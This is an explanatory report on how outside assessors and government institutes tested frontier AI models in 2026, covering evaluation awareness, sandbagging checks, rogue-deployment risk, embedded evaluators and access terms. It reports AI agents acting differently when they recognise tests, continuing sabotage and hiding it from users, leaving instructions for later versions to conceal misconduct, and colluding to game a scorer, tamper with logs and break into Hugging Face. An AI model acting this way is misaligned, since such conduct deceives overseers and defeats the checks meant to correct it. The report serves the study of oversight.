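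A model that cannot scheme effectively poses little risk of this kind, whatever its tendencies. If a model may be able to scheme effectively, an assessor has to judge whether it would do so, and that judgement can be unreliable if the model recognises that it is being tested.

### When the model recognises the test

Testers usually detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning for remarks that it may be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Hobbhahn (2025) reported a rate of 1 to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models. Some models searched for files with names such as "grader.py" and discussed what would satisfy the grader. Hobbhahn also described experiments on whether this awareness changes behaviour. Removing it increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour, which is better evidence of an effect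 than a correlation alone.

A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on their results. Suppose a model deceives people in 10% of the situations it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests. If it recognises 40% of tests, an assessor will measure a deception rate of 6.4%. If a later version recognises 90%, the measured rate will fall to 1.9%, and the new version will seem much more honest even though its behaviour towards real users has not changed.

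In January 2026 this problem helped keep Apollo from reaching a conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's system card as saying that Apollo received an early version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, according to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* (2026), but it declined to give a formal assessment. Ivanov notes that evaluation awareness was one of its reasons. Declining was more honest than publishing a reassuring score that Apollo did not trust, though it did not delay the release. In May Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed.

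GPT-5.6 Sol presented the opposite difficulty. In 16% of samples from Apollo's tests, it mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that this might complicate METR's reassurance. Sol may have noticed fewer tests or noticed them without writing it down. UK AISI's figures for the same model were 3.2% in one test and 9% in another, so the rate also depends on the scenario and perhaps on how each assessor counts.

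When Sol did seem to recognise a test, it was often wrong about the purpose. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, it completely misjudged what Apollo was measuring in about 70% of samples. A wrong guess can still distort a result, because the model may change its behaviour to suit the test it thinks it is taking. In another test, Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer questions incorrectly, and Sol's accuracy did not fall. This is evidence against one simple kind of sandbagging, but not against more elaborate kinds.

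A paper Apollo published in July 2026 gives another reason for caution. It found that the reinforcement learning that developers use for their products makes models more inclined to seek whatever they believe the grader rewards. Visible misbehaviour could therefore decline because models have got better at pleasing graders.

Apollo Research (2026) wants deeper access to models, including white-box access, to help detect when a model has recognised a test. The model's internal activity might show this even when its written reasoning does not. Apollo also proposes that outsiders review how a developer trained a model, examining sensitive internal material but publishing only their conclusion. Apollo acknowledges that pooling expertise in this way works only if such reviews become normal practice, because one cooperative developer would not give a specialist group enough to work on.

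METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5 used two checks for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system's review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which increased METR's confidence in the results. The review depends on the model's reasoning being an accurate record of what it is doing, and the checklist depends on OpenAI's honesty.

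### From testing models to assessing companies

A pre-deployment test comes too late for some of the risks that METR studies. Developers use their newest models internally, often to write code, before releasing them. If a model can do harm by acting on its own, the danger begins with this internal use. So in early 2026 METR tried assessing companies instead of single releases.

METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' full reasoning. They also gave METR non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which non-public facts it could disclose.

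METR assessed whether the companies' AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

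To assess agents' means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that needed stealth, strategic judgement or an understanding of an opponent.

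On motive, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour and relied more on incidents from system cards, the companies' private reports and its own tests. Faced with hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the job or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside an artificial scenario in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. Many of the incidents happened during real work, so they avoid some of the problems with Apollo's invented scenarios, but an assessor can count only those that somebody noticed and was willing to share. On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could be fooled.

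METR also reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. A review in May 2026 covered the risks from automated AI research, and two more that autumn covered Anthropic's August 2026 report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. They could assess the company's reasoning but not check the facts behind it.

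METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further, because Anthropic also shared a large amount of other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On that point METR's view was less reassuring than Anthropic's, and METR was able to publish it, though only in November, almost four months after 15 July.

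### Who could edit or block the findings

METR describes its terms in more detail than most assessors, and they differ a good deal from one project to the next.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (May) | Redact or anonymise its own non-public information; leave the project without METR saying so; no right to approve the report |
| Assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Review and approve the report |
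| Review of Anthropic on misalignment (October) | Veto or redact the review; Anthropic made no redactions |
| Review of Anthropic on automated research (November) | Redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had done so |

For the Sol report, METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR had an informal understanding that these teams would check only for confidential information and intellectual property, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. An informal understanding is least dependable when a finding would seriously damage the developer, which is also when the public would most want to read it. METR warned readers not to treat the assessment as robust formal oversight.

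The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 contain restrictions beyond the right of approval. One excerpt makes the agreement's terms confidential, so an assessor that signed it would need OpenAI's permission to disclose them. Another ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the developer has usually replaced the model.

The Frontier Risk Report avoided the approval problem but had other weaknesses. Companies could leave silently, so readers cannot know whether a fifth one took part and withdrew after seeing the likely findings. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response.

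METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced the project. It challenged redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. Each decision is understandable, but together they probably made the companies look somewhat better than a less dependent assessor would have.

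Money is a smaller problem for METR, which relies on AI companies mainly for access. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for these assessments, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. Of the 15 model reports METR lists from March 2023 to September 2026, it wrote 12 in partnership with either OpenAI or Anthropic. It produced the other three, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, without any company's involvement. Apollo has a different kind of tie, since it tests OpenAI's models and has also worked with OpenAI on a training method to reduce scheming.

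Short test periods make assessment harder for both METR and Apollo. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 only 12 days before the release. An assessor that suspects evaluation awareness has to build more realistic scenarios, run them again and compare the results, possibly for several versions of the model. Short test periods affect a company-wide assessment less because it can follow its own timetable. Both problems eased in October, when Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-level access and the right to publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

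### What the institutes do

UK AISI studies a narrower question about deception, whether a model would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers have the model act as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and look for work that it does badly on purpose. They also examine whether it can tell the simulation from real use. This matters particularly to governments because, if developers hand more of their safety research to models, a model that secretly did it badly could weaken every later safeguard.

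UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol research tasks, and the model never refused to help with them. In a harder test, the institute placed the model partway through a job in which sabotage had already begun. OpenAI's system card reports that Sol continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, the same rate as GPT-5.5 and half that of GPT-5.4. In 76% of the runs where Sol continued, or roughly one run in 130 overall, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but hid it from the user. The comparison with the older models is uncertain because UK AISI could read Sol's full reasoning but not theirs. The institute called its results initial evidence against a strong tendency to sabotage, and warned that it had tried only a limited range of scenarios.

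UK AISI has relied partly on METR's work to assess autonomy. It adapted METR's tasks for the joint tests of 2024, and has since used its own time horizon measure for maths problems that a model must solve without writing out its reasoning. Sol's time horizon was 3.6 minutes and GPT-5.5's was 2.3 minutes. METR's *Featured Research* lists a partnership with UK AISI, membership of the consortium that NIST set up around the US centre, and technical help for the European AI Office. The US centre's published joint assessments with UK AISI cover abilities and safeguards, but not scheming.

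Neither institute appears to have published a company-wide assessment like the Frontier Risk Report. To write one, an institute would need access to models that a developer uses only internally and to its records of what those models have done. The four companies gave METR this access voluntarily, and each could have withdrawn until it approved the disclosure of its own information.

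## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with access much like an employee's. METR was the first to try this, at Anthropic in March 2026. By November both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to longer engagements, though on quite different terms.

### What tests of a finished model miss

Most assessors test a finished or nearly finished model through an API, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers. They can see how the model behaves in their tests, but not what its training rewarded or what copies of it have been doing on the developer's computers.

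A model that lets people switch it off in every test may have learned to accept shutdown in general, or its developer may have trained it on situations very like the tests. Its behaviour would look the same either way, so an assessor would need the training data to tell the difference. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, an Italian news report, attributes this argument to John Steidley of Palisade Research, which has tested whether models resist shutdown.

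Some bad behaviour also appears during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, while in training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misconduct from users. An outsider who received only the finished model might never see those instructions.

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for bringing in outside assessors sooner, but it does not show that they would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own staff had far more access than any assessor, and the agents still carried on for days.

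*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), from the research group GovAI, makes the fullest case for embedding assessors and argues that it can be safer than having them work remotely. An assessor who reads sensitive records on a company computer in a company office cannot easily take them away, whereas a developer that sends them elsewhere has to trust someone else's security. An assessor on site can also follow up a surprise by asking for another log or finding the engineer who wrote the code. If a serious incident happens later, the assessor already has a contract and knows the systems, so an investigation can start sooner.

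Working so closely also has drawbacks. Assessors take up staff time, may accidentally see trade secrets, and may uncover something that gets the company into legal trouble. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising the assessors, restricting what they can take off site, and writing a cooling-off period into their contracts. They also want both sides to agree beforehand on what happens if the law compels an assessor to hand over information. OpenAI has reason to care about this because it is already facing a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general counted the Hugging Face break-in among 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

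Industries such as nuclear power, meat production and banking already have on-site inspectors. Anthropic favors the comparison with banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest firms, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

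### The first engagements

In March, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI systems, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI. In both exercises, the testers found previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI later told METR and Redwood that it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

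CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could read OpenAI's internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They expected more transparency in future assessments.

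The other engagement at OpenAI that summer was an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, according to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They worked at OpenAI for six days in total. OpenAI had planned for two, but invited them back twice to look at more data and run more experiments.

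*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had set its agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days working together on ways to make the automatic scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort.

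The outside team could report all this publicly only because it had been allowed to read the records, but it had very little time. Its three members worked for six days, which gave them at most 18 working days between them, or one for every 67 agents. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident. One AI agent described how another had used stolen login details to submit malicious code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had no specific evidence that it had understated the deception on purpose.

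They also had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too, so they could not rerun the events under slightly different conditions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 after its own incidents. They had no direct access to some of the infrastructure data, and OpenAI set the study period as 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI could redact this report too, but METR was able to state that the text noted every redaction important to the conclusions. That is a considerable improvement on the monitoring exercise, because readers know where those gaps are.

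### The promises of September 2026

In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He also wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices. The same day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no definite commitments for their companies.

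The assessors had their own views on what would make such work credible. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent assessors, endorsed embedding and set out minimum conditions for it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it assesses. Apollo proposed that assessors test specific claims and report on them publicly. METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and freedom to say where the developer had limited its access or redacted its findings.

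The companies worried about their trade secrets. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, how a company rewards its models in training is valuable to competitors and is also the first thing an assessor looking for the causes of deception would want to know.

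The assessors had less bargaining power than the developers. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic", with no uniform rules to fall back on. A developer that dislikes one assessor's conditions can invite a less demanding assessor.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

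The team still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, meaning the design of the networks. Anthropic fears that details of the architecture could leak, because assessors may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share these details after an internal review if the stakes are high enough. METR has separated the team from the rest of its staff, so METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

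Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. This makes an unjustified redaction more embarrassing for Anthropic, although the public still does not see the information.

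These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. It was also in talks with Hugging Face.

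The tiers let Anthropic start with an assessor it does not know well and extend the terms later. They also mean that the public can learn little from the word "embedded" alone, since an assessor in the lowest tier needs the company's permission to publish. METR also needed permission to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

While OpenAI was still negotiating with assessors, it dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

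Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during that investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

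OpenAI said a thorough investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), refers to a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps individual employment matters private. It also promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks.

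Both accounts could be partly true. An employee might tell an assessor something that he considers necessary for the investigation but his employer considers secret. OpenAI has not published evidence of what the three disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether this happened or whether the company used a secrecy rule to remove critics.

The case matters for embedded assessment because evaluators learn little from interviews if employees are afraid to be frank. The three wrote that their dismissals had already made former colleagues more cautious. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back, and in November it chose METR as one of its assessors.

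### OpenAI's agreement with Apollo

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length, and Apollo's are the most detailed. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to study subversion, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions, for example by weakening the safeguards on itself or on later models.

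Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The claims depend on one another. If Apollo Research searches the records of internal use and finds no attempts, this supports the third claim only as far as the fourth is true, because a model that can hide its reasoning could also hide an attempt. The second claim has a familiar weakness, which is that it is difficult to make test results informative beyond the specific settings the testers tried, as Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR. Outsiders have had the least chance to examine the first claim, and it is perhaps the hardest to judge. Apollo acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice, so an assessor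 has no real case to compare the training records with.

In the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, including unreleased ones and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). It will also provide relevant code and training data, the results of test and training runs, and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged. For some training runs, Apollo will be able to see the model's reasoning alongside the rewards it received. This is far more than the model outputs assessors usually work from. Apollo could use it to check whether a behaviour such as hiding errors became more common after training rewarded it.

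OpenAI can still withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but it has agreed not to withhold anything just because it might look bad. Apollo may find this promise hard to check, since it cannot easily tell why OpenAI withheld a document it has never seen.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will list questions that Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be redacted just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Readers might therefore learn that Apollo thinks a training method encourages deception but not see the evidence for it.

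The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others. If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from these discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in the summer, Apollo can check the monitor's logs and report any gap it finds. If those weeks fall outside the agreed period and Apollo cannot get the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. OpenAI can decline. Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot report what the engineer said. An employee who is not on the approved list would have to let the company know before properly discussing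 a serious worry, which is a lot to ask so soon after the dismissals.

Some of this is reasonable, because engineers misremember things and a formal statement protects the company from having an offhand remark published as fact. But private interviews with staff the assessor chooses, followed by a check on what they said, would also deal with that problem.

The other three agreements differ in purpose. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the monitoring. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI applies after a model's main training. Goodfire will study the internal activity of models during training, mainly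 to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. It is closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation than to a check on the company, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

### How the terms compare with the promises

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that any such agreement has to cover: what assessors examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when assessments take place, what terms apply, what assessors can publish, and where they can raise serious concerns. The table compares GovAI's recommendations with the two most detailed agreements, treating length and timing together.

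| Question | GovAI's recommendation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | At least the monitoring of internal agents, controls on those agents, and alignment | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Information | The same access as staff who assess risk or senior alignment researchers; reasons for any refusal | Roughly that of the risk assessment teams, with a few closed categories | Material relevant to the claims, for selected models and periods; approved staff only |
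| Length and timing | Continuous, with extra investigations after serious incidents | Amodei promised an ongoing arrangement | Four months |
| Terms | Access, security, independence and legal protections agreed beforehand | Binding agreements; a team separated from METR's other work | Agreed grounds for withholding information; Apollo may explain the terms publicly |
| Publication | Detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly | Two reports; OpenAI may redact evidence |
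| Escalation | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body | Apparently none announced | Apparently none announced |

Anthropic's terms for METR come fairly close to these recommendations. OpenAI's terms for Apollo meet some of them. Two reports in four months would be more frequent than one a quarter, but the narrow scope and the approved list of staff make it hard to call Apollo's access employee-like. Apollo considers employee-level access necessary for a truly independent assessment, and called the pilot an ambitious first step towards it.

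In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx thinks these conversations matter because they show assessors what they have overlooked. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

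OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary pledge that six companies signed in September, and did not mention what Altman had promised. He was still pleased that OpenAI had let credible assessors in without being forced to. Both reactions are fair, because Apollo will probably learn more about the training of a leading closed model than any outside group before it, but under terms that fall well short of what Altman offered.

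Escalation is the weakest point in both agreements. Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious concerns the company fails to resolve go to an oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and that the company then publish which recommendations it will adopt. They think the worst cases should eventually go to a government body. Without a way to escalate, an assessor who found something alarming in the second week might have to choose between persuading the staff responsible and waiting for the assessor's next report.

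A broader assessment will also be harder to do well. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the GovAI paper, told NPR that widening an evaluation from one model to a whole system, and then to many agents working together, adds sources of variation in the results. "It's a mess," she said. Access to everything a company does would give assessors more evidence, but they have few tested methods for using it to judge risk.

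### Independence and money

Anthropic requires embedded evaluators to have deep expertise, real independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. It defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. The first embedded evaluator it named, in September, was the consultancy Accenture, which does not easily fit this description. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and assess whether they behave as intended.

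Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Each also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The evaluators' open letter objected to this kind of tie. Accenture helps to sell Claude, and a harsh report could hurt those sales, so there is a conflict of interest even if the team writing the report is scrupulous. Accenture can supply many people quickly, which few non-profits can do. That would be a good reason to hire it to build and run tests, but a weaker reason to rely on it for a public verdict.

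METR avoids this conflict by refusing payment. It took none for the Hugging Face investigation, according to a statement quoted in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, or for the assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. OpenAI did cover the cost of running the models that analysed the Hugging Face records, which METR put at about $400,000 at normal prices. Free use of the models is a real benefit even if it is not income, because a small group could hardly have afforded that amount.

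Assessors that refuse fees need money from elsewhere. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times what the US centre receives in a year, although METR may spend it over a longer period. Few other assessors could copy this model. Anthropic is discussing pilots in which other non-profits would use their own funds, but this will suit only those with generous donors.

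Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation in 2026, a type of company that has a stated public purpose but can still make a profit. It bars employees from working on any developer in which they have a financial interest. This rule covers individuals, but the larger risk is that the organisation comes to depend on a few customers. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays for the four-month pilot. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor is not at arm's length from a customer that recently wanted to buy it.

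Anthropic and OpenAI choose which outside evaluators come in and what they work on, regardless of who pays. Neither METR nor Apollo could complete an investigation if its host company ended the arrangement.

### What has reached the public

As of December 2026, none of the assessors working under the new agreements appears to have published its findings. Apollo did not say when its pilot would start, and METR's team had been at Anthropic for only about two months.

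The closest thing to an embedded evaluation is METR's November review of automated research at Anthropic, which included staff interviews. The review found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR's work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

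McCandlish also wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. Anthropic had removed the details of what was driving the speed-up because they were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. His second reason is serious because faster progress elsewhere would increase the risk that METR was worried about. But the redactions mean readers have to take METR's word for the finding, and the embedded team's first report may contain similar gaps because Anthropic regards details of training as trade secrets.

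## Who sees a new model first: Washington, London and the developers in 2026

Embedded assessors work inside a developer by invitation, and government institutes also need the developer's consent. In September 2026 UK AISI learned that it could lose access to American models because the White House objected. By then the US Commerce Department's testing centre was running one government route for testing models before release, and the US security agencies were setting up another.

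### The US centre's agreements

On 5 May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre can test the companies' models before public release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. It had also renegotiated its existing agreements to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the centre now had agreements with five leading developers.

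Developers often give the centre models with reduced safeguards or none. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where NNSA had tested Claude.

By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. Its public reports appear to cover only a small part of these. NIST expects the agreements to encourage voluntary product improvements and to keep the government informed about international competition in AI. The announcement includes no minimum testing period and no information about who may publish the results.

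Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the centre was soon told to take the announcement down because the White House was still working out an executive order on AI. When the order came, it did not mention the centre.

### A second route through the security agencies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, seeking up to 30 days of government access to frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links the order to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers in April. An early draft would have made government vetting mandatory, and a later one asked for 90 days of access.

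*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified process for benchmarking a model's ability to attack computer systems. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department has only a consultative role, through the director of NIST.

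A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give agencies access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order counts the 30 days back from the partners' access, not from public release as Axios and others described it, and the partners may get access well before the public does. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that Charnock and colleagues propose as a minimum. However, the order sets only an upper limit, so a developer could offer three days.

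The order rules out any licence or compulsory approval. It does not require a developer to delay a release or fix what the agencies find. David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI, called the shorter window "a game changer" because companies could comply without holding up new models. He also understood the order to apply only to models with a large jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to minor updates, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

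On the day of the order, OpenAI called for stronger measures: compulsory pre-release testing by CAISI, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI's motives may be mixed, since large companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones, and the requirement might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

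| | US centre's agreements | Framework under Order 14409 | UK AISI's arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | National security risks in general | Cyber attack | Cyber attack, biology, chemistry, sabotage and others |
| Models | Those of five developers with announced agreements | Closed models above a classified threshold | Whatever developers share, and any public model |
| Access before release | Yes; no period announced | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Yes, by agreement; often short |
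| Public results | Paused, with at least one exception | None promised | Many reports and summaries |
| Power to block a release | None | None | None |

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, but Axios could not find out what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as it reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went over it with invited companies the next day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present, and no agreements followed, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House planned to give the details only to participating companies, so allied governments did not know them either, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework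 under wraps* (2026).

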